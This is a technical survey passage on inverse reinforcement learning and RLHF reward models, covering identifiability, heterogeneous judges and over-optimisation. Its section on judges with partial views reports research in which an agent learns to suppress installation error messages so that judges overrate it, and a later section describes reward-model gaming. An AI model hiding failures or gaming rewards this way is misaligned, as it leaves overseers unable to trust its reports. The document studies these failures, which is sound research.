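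Here $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$, $Q$ is the action value, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

$$Q(o,a) - Q(o,b) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(b \mid o)}$$

Suppose someone picks A over B 73 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so at a temperature of 1, A's utility to them is about 1 higher than B's. If they picked A 95 per cent of the time, the difference would be about 3. The choices don't reveal the temperature, so weak preferences in a careful person look the same as strong preferences in an erratic one.

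Economists had been using this rule for decades before Ng and Russell's paper. In their version, the person always makes the best choice, and it looks random only because the person has passing reasons that the analyst can't see. In the machine-learning version, the agent prefers to vary its actions. Rawat and Rust show that both versions lead to the same formulas.

### From values to rewards

The values in these formulas include whatever the agent expects to gain later. Inverse Q-learning subtracts those later gains to find the reward for the action itself.

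In the two-round example from the first section, A is worth 5 in the first round. In the second round, A is worth 1 if the agent opened with A and 7 if it opened with B. B is worth 4 in both rounds. An agent that plans ahead with a temperature of 1 opens with B 88 per cent of the time, and an analyst who ignored the second round would conclude that B is worth 2 more than A.

An analyst who knows that B is always worth 4 can do better by working backwards:

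1. After opening with A, the agent picks B 95 per cent of the time. A must be worth 3 less than B, which makes it 1. After opening with B, the agent picks A 95 per cent of the time, so A must be worth 7.
2. The value of reaching a situation is $V = \log \sum_a \exp Q(a)$ at this temperature. That gives 4.05 after A and 7.05 after B, slightly more than the better action is worth, because the formula also counts the agent's passing reasons for choosing the other one.
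3. Opening with B is therefore worth $4 + 7.05 = 11.05$ in the long run. Opening with A is worth 2 less, or 9.05.
4. Subtracting the 4.05 that comes later leaves 5, the correct reward for A.

The general formula, with discount factor $\gamma$ and next situation $s'$, is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Real data rarely contain enough choices to estimate every probability this way, so the program searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

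### Public goods players who change their minds

Hausladen and colleagues applied inverse Q-learning to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. Earlier attempts to sort such players into types had left up to a third of them labelled "confused" or "other". The researchers wanted to know whether these players also followed a pattern.

They first grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time. Suppose two players give everything at first and nothing later, but one stops after round 2 and the other after round 6. A round-by-round comparison shows them differing completely in rounds 3 to 6. Dynamic time warping allows one round in one series to match several rounds in the other, as long as the order stays the same. The generous rounds then match each other, as do the selfish rounds, so the distance between the two players is zero. The researchers compared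 both the player's own contributions and the average of the rest of the group, and found six clusters in the ten-round games.

Hausladen and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical version of inverse Q-learning to each cluster. The model has two reward functions, called intentions, and a player has some probability of switching between them after each round. The researchers divided the player's contributions and the others' average into five levels each, so an intention is a table of 25 rewards. The program estimates the probability that a player was following each intention in each round. The researchers labelled one intention cooperative, because its probability tended to peak when contributions did, and labelled the other defecting.

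| Type in the ten-round games | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Free riders | Low throughout |
| Switchers | Alternate between high and low, often from one round to the next |
| Threshold switchers | Nearly everything, then suddenly almost nothing, starting in any round |
| Farsighted free riders | High at first, then falling, with most of the collapse near the end |
| Unconditional cooperators | High even when the others give little |
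| Consistent cooperators | High in groups where the others also give a lot |

Across all the games, 628 people, or 21.4 per cent, belonged to the new type, switchers, whose clusters met three criteria for frequent switching. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that a low contribution from such a player is often temporary, so other players may do better to wait than to retaliate.

The share of Switchers fell as games got longer, from 41 per cent in 7-round games to 34 per cent in 10-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and zero in 30-round games. The researchers suggest that people explore at first and settle down with experience. But all the 7-round games came from one study with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, whereas most players in the longer games were in groups of 3 to 5, and some of the 20-round games allowed punishment. The data can't separate the effect of length from the effects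 of these other differences.

Switching is also hard to distinguish from randomness. The estimated chance that a Switcher changes intention is between 39 and 48 per cent per round. At exactly 50 per cent, the intention in each round would be independent of the one before, and a player with a single reward function that values high and low contributions equally could behave in the same way. Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions because adding the second gave the largest improvement in predicting new data. But it also raised a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters by 75. Lower values are normally better, so that criterion alone would have favoured one reward function.

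The robustness checks support the overall grouping more than the classification of individuals. When the researchers repeated the clustering on 100 random samples of 80 per cent of the players, the new groupings closely matched the original, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Yet individual players returned to their original cluster only 29.9 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent by chance. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the program numbered the clusters differently from one sample to the next. More than a quarter of players were closer to another cluster than to their own, and the average Switcher fitted the Switcher cluster no better than the nearest alternative.

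The method also assumes that players have learned the long-run value of every contribution level. Its discount factor of 0.99 implies that they look roughly 100 rounds ahead, but the games last at most 30. The situation in the model doesn't include the round number, so a player who stops contributing because the game is about to end appears to have changed intention. And if some players contribute because they misunderstand the game, as Burton-Chellew and West argue, the method will record their mistake as a reward for contributing.

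### Different utilities, same behaviour

Even with perfect data, many reward functions would fit the observed behaviour. The simplest solution to Ng and Russell's problem is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action optimal, including the observed ones. In a one-step choice, the softmax rule excludes this solution if the agent picks one action more often than another. But the choice probabilities stay the same if we add 10 to every reward, or if we double both the rewards and the temperature.

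Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, and define

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Any amount $h$ adds on entering a situation is subtracted on the next step, so $r'$ and $r$ lead to the same behaviour. In the two-round example, an analyst could lower the reward for opening with A from 5 to 2 and raise every reward that follows it by 3 without changing the total for any sequence of moves.

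The two versions lead to different predictions when the environment changes. If the game ended after one round, the agent would prefer A, worth 5, to B, worth 4, but an analyst using the altered rewards would value A at 2 and predict B. Rawat and Rust give an example with a simulated four-legged robot. After researchers disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely when trained with a method that mixes rewards with the workings of the environment, but learned to crawl with a method designed to separate the two.

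### Preferences or irrationality

All of this assumes the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour, the only part the analyst sees.

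Someone who always picks A over B may prefer A and choose well, prefer B and always choose what they like least, or care about neither and pick A out of habit. More observations, even in new environments, can't distinguish between these explanations, because each can be extended to fit any behaviour.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The behaviour can be computed from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The habit account is the behaviour plus a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as an account can be. A realistic description of a person's wants and biases is probably longer. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also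 reverses an account while making the program hardly any longer.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest, but they would first have to know which account is right.

A machine that acts on what it infers without assumptions about the planner risks a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody is being irrational.

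### Narrowing the answer

One approach is to report every reward function that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst states a limit on how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible result, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all these limits.

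For example, suppose one person picks A half the time and loses at most 0.5 per choice on average. The values of A and B can then differ by at most 1. Another person picks A nine times in ten and also loses at most 0.5 per choice on average, so B can be better than A by at most about 0.56. Combining the two limits, A is worth between 0.56 less and 1 more than B.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that under certain conditions the set shrinks towards the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. But a reward that is the same for every action always remains in the set, because every demonstrator's loss under it is zero, so the researchers need another rule to exclude such rewards. The limits on each demonstrator's losses are also normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the analyst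 has to get them from a source other than the behaviour.

Another response is to observe the same agent in different environments. An analyst who also saw the one-round game would see the agent choose A, and would therefore reject the altered rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. This removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but only if the analyst already knows the agent's planner.

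Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every situation, as the analyst did above by setting B to 4. With five situations and five actions, as in Hausladen and colleagues' tables, the analyst has to find 25 rewards, but behaviour provides only four independent probabilities per situation, or 20 in all. Fixing one reward per situation reduces the number of unknown rewards to 20, which matches the number of independent probabilities.

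That count assumes we know the player's beliefs about which of the five situations follows each action, which would otherwise add another 100 unknown probabilities. Analysts usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. Sometimes they can do the opposite and infer beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred the servers' beliefs about their chances from their choice of serve. The researchers attributed the players' mistakes to distorted beliefs.

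### The analyst recovers the agent's estimate

Rational expectations are a poor assumption for an agent that learned from biased experience. The agent in the earlier example still values A at 5, although $h = 1$ now occurs less often and A is worth only 3. B is worth 4. With a temperature of 1, the agent picks A 73 per cent of the time, so an analyst who assumes rational expectations concludes that A is worth 1 more than B, when it is actually worth 1 less. The analyst has correctly recovered the agent's estimate of the difference but mistaken it for the true difference.

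The same happens with other kinds of biased experience. The table assumes that A is now worth 3 in every case and that the agent has stopped learning.

| What the agent learned from | Its estimate of A | How often it picks A | Value of A minus value of B, as inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials under present conditions | 3 | 27% | −1 |
| Random trials when $h = 1$ half the time | 5 | 73% | +1 |
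| The insider's records | 7.9 | 98% | +3.9 |
| One unlucky trial | 0 | 2% | −4 |

The analyst can learn what A is worth only from the first agent's behaviour, and more observations of the other agents would make the analyst more certain of the wrong answer.

Assuming rational expectations can also distort the estimated utility function. Suppose the analyst knows that A yields nothing when $h = 0$ and wants to find its payoff when $h = 1$. The analyst measures that $h = 1$ in 30 per cent of cases, assumes that the agent knows this, and solves $0.3x = 5$. The answer is 16.7, although the true payoff is 10. An analyst who knew that $h = 1$ half the time when the agent was learning would solve $0.5x = 5$ and get 10. The agent's choices are the same in both calculations, so the analyst can't determine the payoff from them without knowing about the agent's past.

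An agent that is still learning reveals more about its utility than one whose behaviour has settled, because its choices change as its estimates do. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses these changes to infer the hidden rule that determines each player's payoff. In a public goods game, for example, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing whenever the return per unit is below 1. The players' final behaviour therefore doesn't reveal the return, but how quickly they stop contributing can. The method simulates how the agents would learn under a candidate payoff rule, then adjusts the rule until the simulated choices match the observed ones. An and Du prove that differences in payoff between an agent's actions are identifiable if the agent chooses by the softmax rule and the data vary enough.

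An and Du's simulated agents, however, update their estimate of every action after each round, using the payoff that action would have given, whereas the agents in this report's earlier cases learn only from the action they took. An analyst who applied An and Du's learning model to those earlier agents would misjudge how quickly they should learn, and so misjudge the payoffs.

### Information missing from the record

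The analyst may also know less than the agent did. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records leave out blood pressure. An analyst using standard inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake in a quarter of cases.

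The same problem arises with the insider, who strongly prefers A when $h = 1$ and B otherwise. Across all the records, the insider picks A 34 per cent of the time, which looks like a mild preference for B.

Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information it would take to make doctors' choices look optimal. Their program first finds the single reward function that best explains all the recorded behaviour. It then holds that function fixed and adds a separate correction for each patient's course of treatment, keeping the corrections as small as possible. Large corrections suggest that the doctors were acting on something important that nobody recorded.

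In simulations, the corrections grew as the researchers hid more relevant information and stayed small when they hid only unimportant details. The method doesn't recover the missing information, though, and it relies on trusting the experts. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could still conclude that the doctors were wrong.

Benac and colleagues distinguish this from the case where neither the analyst nor the agent sees a variable $h$. An agent that can't see $h$ can't act on its value, so adding $h$ to the records wouldn't explain the agent's choices. The analyst would have to find out what the agent believed about $h$.

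### Selfishness, altruism and the company people keep

With several agents, the analyst also has to work out whose rewards each one cares about. An agent that leaves an apple for someone else may be generous, or may not like apples. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by watching the same agents in different groups. They assume that agent $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on

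$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism. A selfish agent has $\lambda_i = 0$, and a spiteful one has a negative $\lambda_i$.

If the agent still leaves the apple when its partner has no use for apples, generosity can't be the reason. Villin and Dimitrakakis generalise this idea by proving that if the analyst sees each agent in two groups that lead to sufficiently different behaviour, the analyst can recover every agent's altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. The proof assumes that agents choose by a softmax rule and respond to one another in equilibrium, although the researchers' preferred method doesn't require this.

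In random three-player games, that method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 (random guessing scores 1) when given data from several groups. With the same amount of data from a single group, the error was 0.352. Another of their methods did almost as well with one group as with several in these games, but was less reliable with four players.

They also tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The program used the chefs' behaviour to infer what each one wanted, then created an artificial partner whose altruism the researchers could set to any level. The partner behaved almost exactly as it would have given the chefs' true rewards. An existing method that learned from a single pair of chefs failed to distinguish spite from preference. When the researchers made its artificial partner more altruistic, the other chef was no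 better off, and sometimes worse off.

The theory assumes that agents know one another's rewards. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* don't, and judge others' rewards by their own. Suppose such an agent gives half as much weight to another agent's reward as to its own. If the other agent gets 2 from an apple but the first agent thinks it gets only 1, the first agent will value that apple at 0.5. An analyst who knew the true reward was 2, and assumed the agent knew it too, would mistake the agent's ignorance for lower altruism and infer a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

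### Paying agents to reveal their utilities

So far the analyst has only watched, but in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the analyst can also intervene. The analyst, called the *principal*, watches agents play the same game repeatedly and can pay them for choosing particular actions. At the start, the principal knows which actions are available but not what they are worth to the agents, who may not know this either.

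When an agent settles on B because B is worth more to it than A, the principal learns only which option the agent prefers. If the principal has to pay an extra 1 for A before the agent is willing to play either, the principal also learns that B is worth 1 more than A to the agent.

Raising the payment for A until the agent switches to it can fail to reveal the utility of an agent that learns. Such an agent's choices depend on everything it has earned so far, so it may keep playing A long after the payment has stopped, or ignore a new payment for many rounds. The payment at which it switches then reflects its history more than its utility.

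Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the principal play against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus the payment, and the principal tries to minimise the same total, within limits on the payments. The principal therefore moves money from the actions the agent plays most to the others. This game has only one equilibrium, in which the payments cancel the differences in utility and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. If B is worth 1 more than A, the payment for A ends up 1 higher. The principal estimates the utilities by averaging the payments over all rounds and reversing the sign. Because of the averaging, the effect of delays in the agent's responses fades over time.

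With several agents, the principal also sends each one signals, which separate their learning problems so that it can treat each as it would a single agent. The theorem states that the principal can learn every agent's utility function to within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ in

$$\frac{M^{O(1)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, where $M$ is the number of possible combinations of actions and $O(1)$ stands for a fixed exponent. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. No method can do better, except perhaps by lowering the exponent. The number of rounds could still be very large in practice, since four players with 21 possible contributions each have 194,481 combinations. The minimum total payment grows in proportion to the minimum number of rounds.

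The principal learns only how an agent's own actions affect that agent's utility. In the public goods game with a return of 0.35, it could learn that each unit a selfish player contributes lowers that player's payoff by 0.65, but not how much the player gains from others' contributions, because the player can't change those contributions and they don't affect its choice.

The theorem's central assumption is that the agents are *no-regret* learners. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. For each signal the agent receives, regret must grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem also requires that the utilities be fixed and bounded, and that the principal see how the agents choose.

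Many of the agents in earlier sections don't meet this standard. A greedy learner stuck on B when A is worth 5 loses 1 in every round. So does the agent that goes on valuing A at 5 when it is worth 3. Even a learner that makes 10 per cent of its choices at random has a small loss that never shrinks. A no-regret learner can't repeat a harmful mistake indefinitely. If it starts with the wrong value for A, its choices eventually reflect what A yields, so the payments reveal the utility instead of the old estimate. If a hidden variable makes that utility vary at random, the payments can reveal its average but not the individual payoffs that make it up.

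Earlier work showed that a principal who can influence agents only through its own moves in the game can't always infer their utilities without knowing how they learn. Payments remove that obstacle because the principal is assumed to know exactly how much each one adds to an agent's utility. But this is an assumption about what the agent wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to it. An agent that hated money and always chose what it liked least would respond to every payment in the same way as one that loved money and always chose what it liked most.

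## Reward models trained on human comparisons

People who can't demonstrate what they want or rate it numerically can often still pick the better of two results. A reward model turns these choices into scores, and a learner can then train on the scores as if they were outcomes.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* to train behaviour that is hard to score with a formula. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

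### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each result $x$ a score $r(x)$. The probability that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the softmax rule from the last section with two options and a temperature of 1. To fit a network to the choices, the training program minimises

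$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred result scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so their overall level is arbitrary, as it is for rewards inferred from behaviour. A single choice also gives no more information about strength of preference than Jäger's good/bad labels did.

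Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. An agent acted and trained on the predicted rewards, a person compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour, and a program refitted the reward model to all the choices so far. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards in it. When fitting the model, they also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better.

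With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In one game the agent never got past the first level, but in a racing game it beat the agent with the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. Regression on each clip's true total reward, using squared error, worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, where reward sizes varied widely, and about as well on the Atari games.

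Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other kinds of reward that current training combines with this one. Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer automatically, for example against a known solution to a mathematics problem. Rubrics split quality into explicit criteria, and another language model scores the answer on each one. According to *CDRRM* (2026), the field has shifted towards reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge an answer.

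### Pooling judges who want different things

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per answer explains everybody's choices. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of judges value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. Each judge always picks the answer they value more. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so its fitted score is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher than B's. But A's average utility is 0.6 and B's is 4. A regression on the judges' reported utilities would rank B first.

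The comparisons do not record that the minority values B at 10. If the minority valued B at only 1, every judge would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4. A method that uses only the choices must give the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

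*Hidden context* is anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge followed. Pooling comparisons across hidden contexts is harmless if the hidden context acts like the same kind of noise on every option. It distorts the ranking when some people care far more about certain options than other people do.

What the reward model learns is a vote count. An option's *Borda count* is its average share of wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the minimum of the loss, no change to any single score helps, which means that for every option $a$

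$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually has. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the order of the scores is the order of the actual wins. (The full theorem includes a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

With two options, the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice. A third option can change that:

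| Option | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average utility | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| C | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | 20% |

A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B now has the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A in 58 per cent of comparisons, but judges choose B in only 40 per cent. The ranking changed because of the other comparisons the judges made, even though their preferences between A and B stayed the same.

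B also has the highest average utility in this table, but that is a coincidence. If the minority valued B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, the choices and scores would be the same, but A would have the highest average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda rule favours consensus candidates and can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as A does.

Judges can also exploit the rule. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would drop to 40 per cent and A would come first again. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the result still follows the Borda count.

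Inconsistent judges would reveal more about the strength of their preferences. If each judge followed the softmax rule at a temperature of 1, the majority, with only a small preference for A, would pick it 73 per cent of the time, while the minority would almost never pick it. A would then win 44 per cent of comparisons with B, and the model would rank B first.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this kind of noise to limit how bad the Borda winner can be. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow them, the best option's average utility is at most

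$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner. The limit is 1.17 for $\beta = 1$ and 25 for $\beta = 10$, and it grows without bound as judges become perfectly consistent.

### Predicting a range of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one score. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

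$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A second version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility levels. A wide distribution is a warning that the answer's value depends on something hidden.

They tested both versions on a public dataset of chatbot answers. For half of the comparisons, judges had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. The reward models didn't receive information about which criterion the judges had used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

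| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Utility levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
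| Utility levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, so it scores badly. The gain comes entirely from this caution, since without it both new models chose the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The test covers only the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

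The distributions revealed the hidden context. In the model's estimates, the answers themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture of the two. The second version showed the same drop.

Predicting distributions doesn't avoid the impossibility result, however. In the two-option example, the model can learn from the 60–40 split only that the means of A and B differ by a quarter of their combined spread, not that B is worth 10 to anyone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the related problem that a split may reflect lasting differences between people, or near-ties that judges had to break because the form offered only two answers. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, let their judges declare a tie.

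*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares the model's predicted reward distributions with repeated human ratings of the same answers. Those ratings often form separate clusters, which a single mean and spread can't represent. The predicted distributions were more likely to have several peaks when people disagreed more.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the agents of earlier sections, the learner lacked information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the reverse case, in which the learner sees everything and the judge doesn't. One of their examples is an agent that installs software for a user and can suppress error messages. The judge sees only the log. The following numbers illustrate the problem:

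| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Installation works, error messages on | Success | 10 |
| Installation works, error messages off | Success | 9 |
| Installation fails, error messages on | Error | −5 |
| Installation fails, error messages off | Nothing | −6 |
| Agent doesn't try | Nothing | 0 |

Suppose that whenever the log doesn't show whether the agent turned the messages off, the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it did. The judge then values a success at $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 9 = 9.9$ and an empty log at $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$.

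If installation works half the time, leaving the messages on is worth 2.5 and turning them off is worth 1.5. The judge estimates these values as 2.45 and 4.65. The reward model learns the judge's estimates, so an agent trained on it turns the messages off. It would leave them on only if the judge were at least 83 per cent sure that an empty log concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their own example, and simulated agents changed their behaviour exactly at the predicted point.

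Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent raises its apparent performance by making the judge overestimate it more. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, the agent accepts worse true performance to stop the judge from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally prints nothing and the judge is suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. They prove that when the situation fully determines what the judge sees, an agent that does best by the judge's standard but not by the true one must show at least one of these failures.

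A program that knows what the judge believes can correct for some of this. It can work out, for instance, that 9.9 is an average over two kinds of success. But true values of 10 and 9 give that average, and so do 9 and 18. With the second pair, turning the messages off really would be better, at 6 against 2. In general, let $G$ list the true value of every possible course of events and let $B$ be the table of the judge's beliefs. The judge's choices depend only on the averages $BG$, so they fit every

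$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad BG' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any change that some reward function could produce. Unlike the arbitrary level of the scores, this ambiguity can change which behaviour is best.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four cases with simulated judges. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, while training that used the judge's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case still didn't determine the answer.

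The problem has also occurred with real judges. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites an earlier case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes interpreting such feedback as being about what the judges believed had happened. *RLHS* (2025) instead simulates the consequences of an answer before asking for feedback.

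Judges may also be wrong about what the agent will do later. A route past a cliff may be best for an agent that never slips and terrible for one that sometimes does. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount.

### Which comparisons people make

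A reward model can learn from judges only about results like the ones they compared, even if the judges are well informed and agree. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training added the agent's new behaviour to the data, as iterative retraining does for Jäger's agents.

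A program can also try to choose informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports good results for a newer selection method with simulated judges. With labels from a real crowd, however, none of the selection methods tested beat random choice. The paper suggests that the reason may be differences between the judges, which asking more people would not resolve.

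### When higher scores mean worse results

Optimising for a reward model's score favours the results that the model overrates. Suppose a program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. One answer in a hundred has a true quality of −2 but contains a phrase that gives it the top score. The model scores all the other answers correctly, and their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

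| Answers to choose from | Chance that the flawed kind wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |

As $n$ grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its quality rises and then falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. A test on randomly chosen answers would hardly detect this fault, since 99 per cent of the scores are right.

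Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Getting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the comparisons from which other reward models learned, and it later measured the true quality of the optimised answers. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed the curve

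$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised answers have moved from those of the original model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods without a separate reward model.

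How far it is safe to optimise depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest divergence allowed. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't help anyone do better than pick the best of those. Concentrating on the best of $n$ answers also takes a divergence of about $\log n$. Allowing much more divergence than $\log M$ therefore adds risk without adding any gain.

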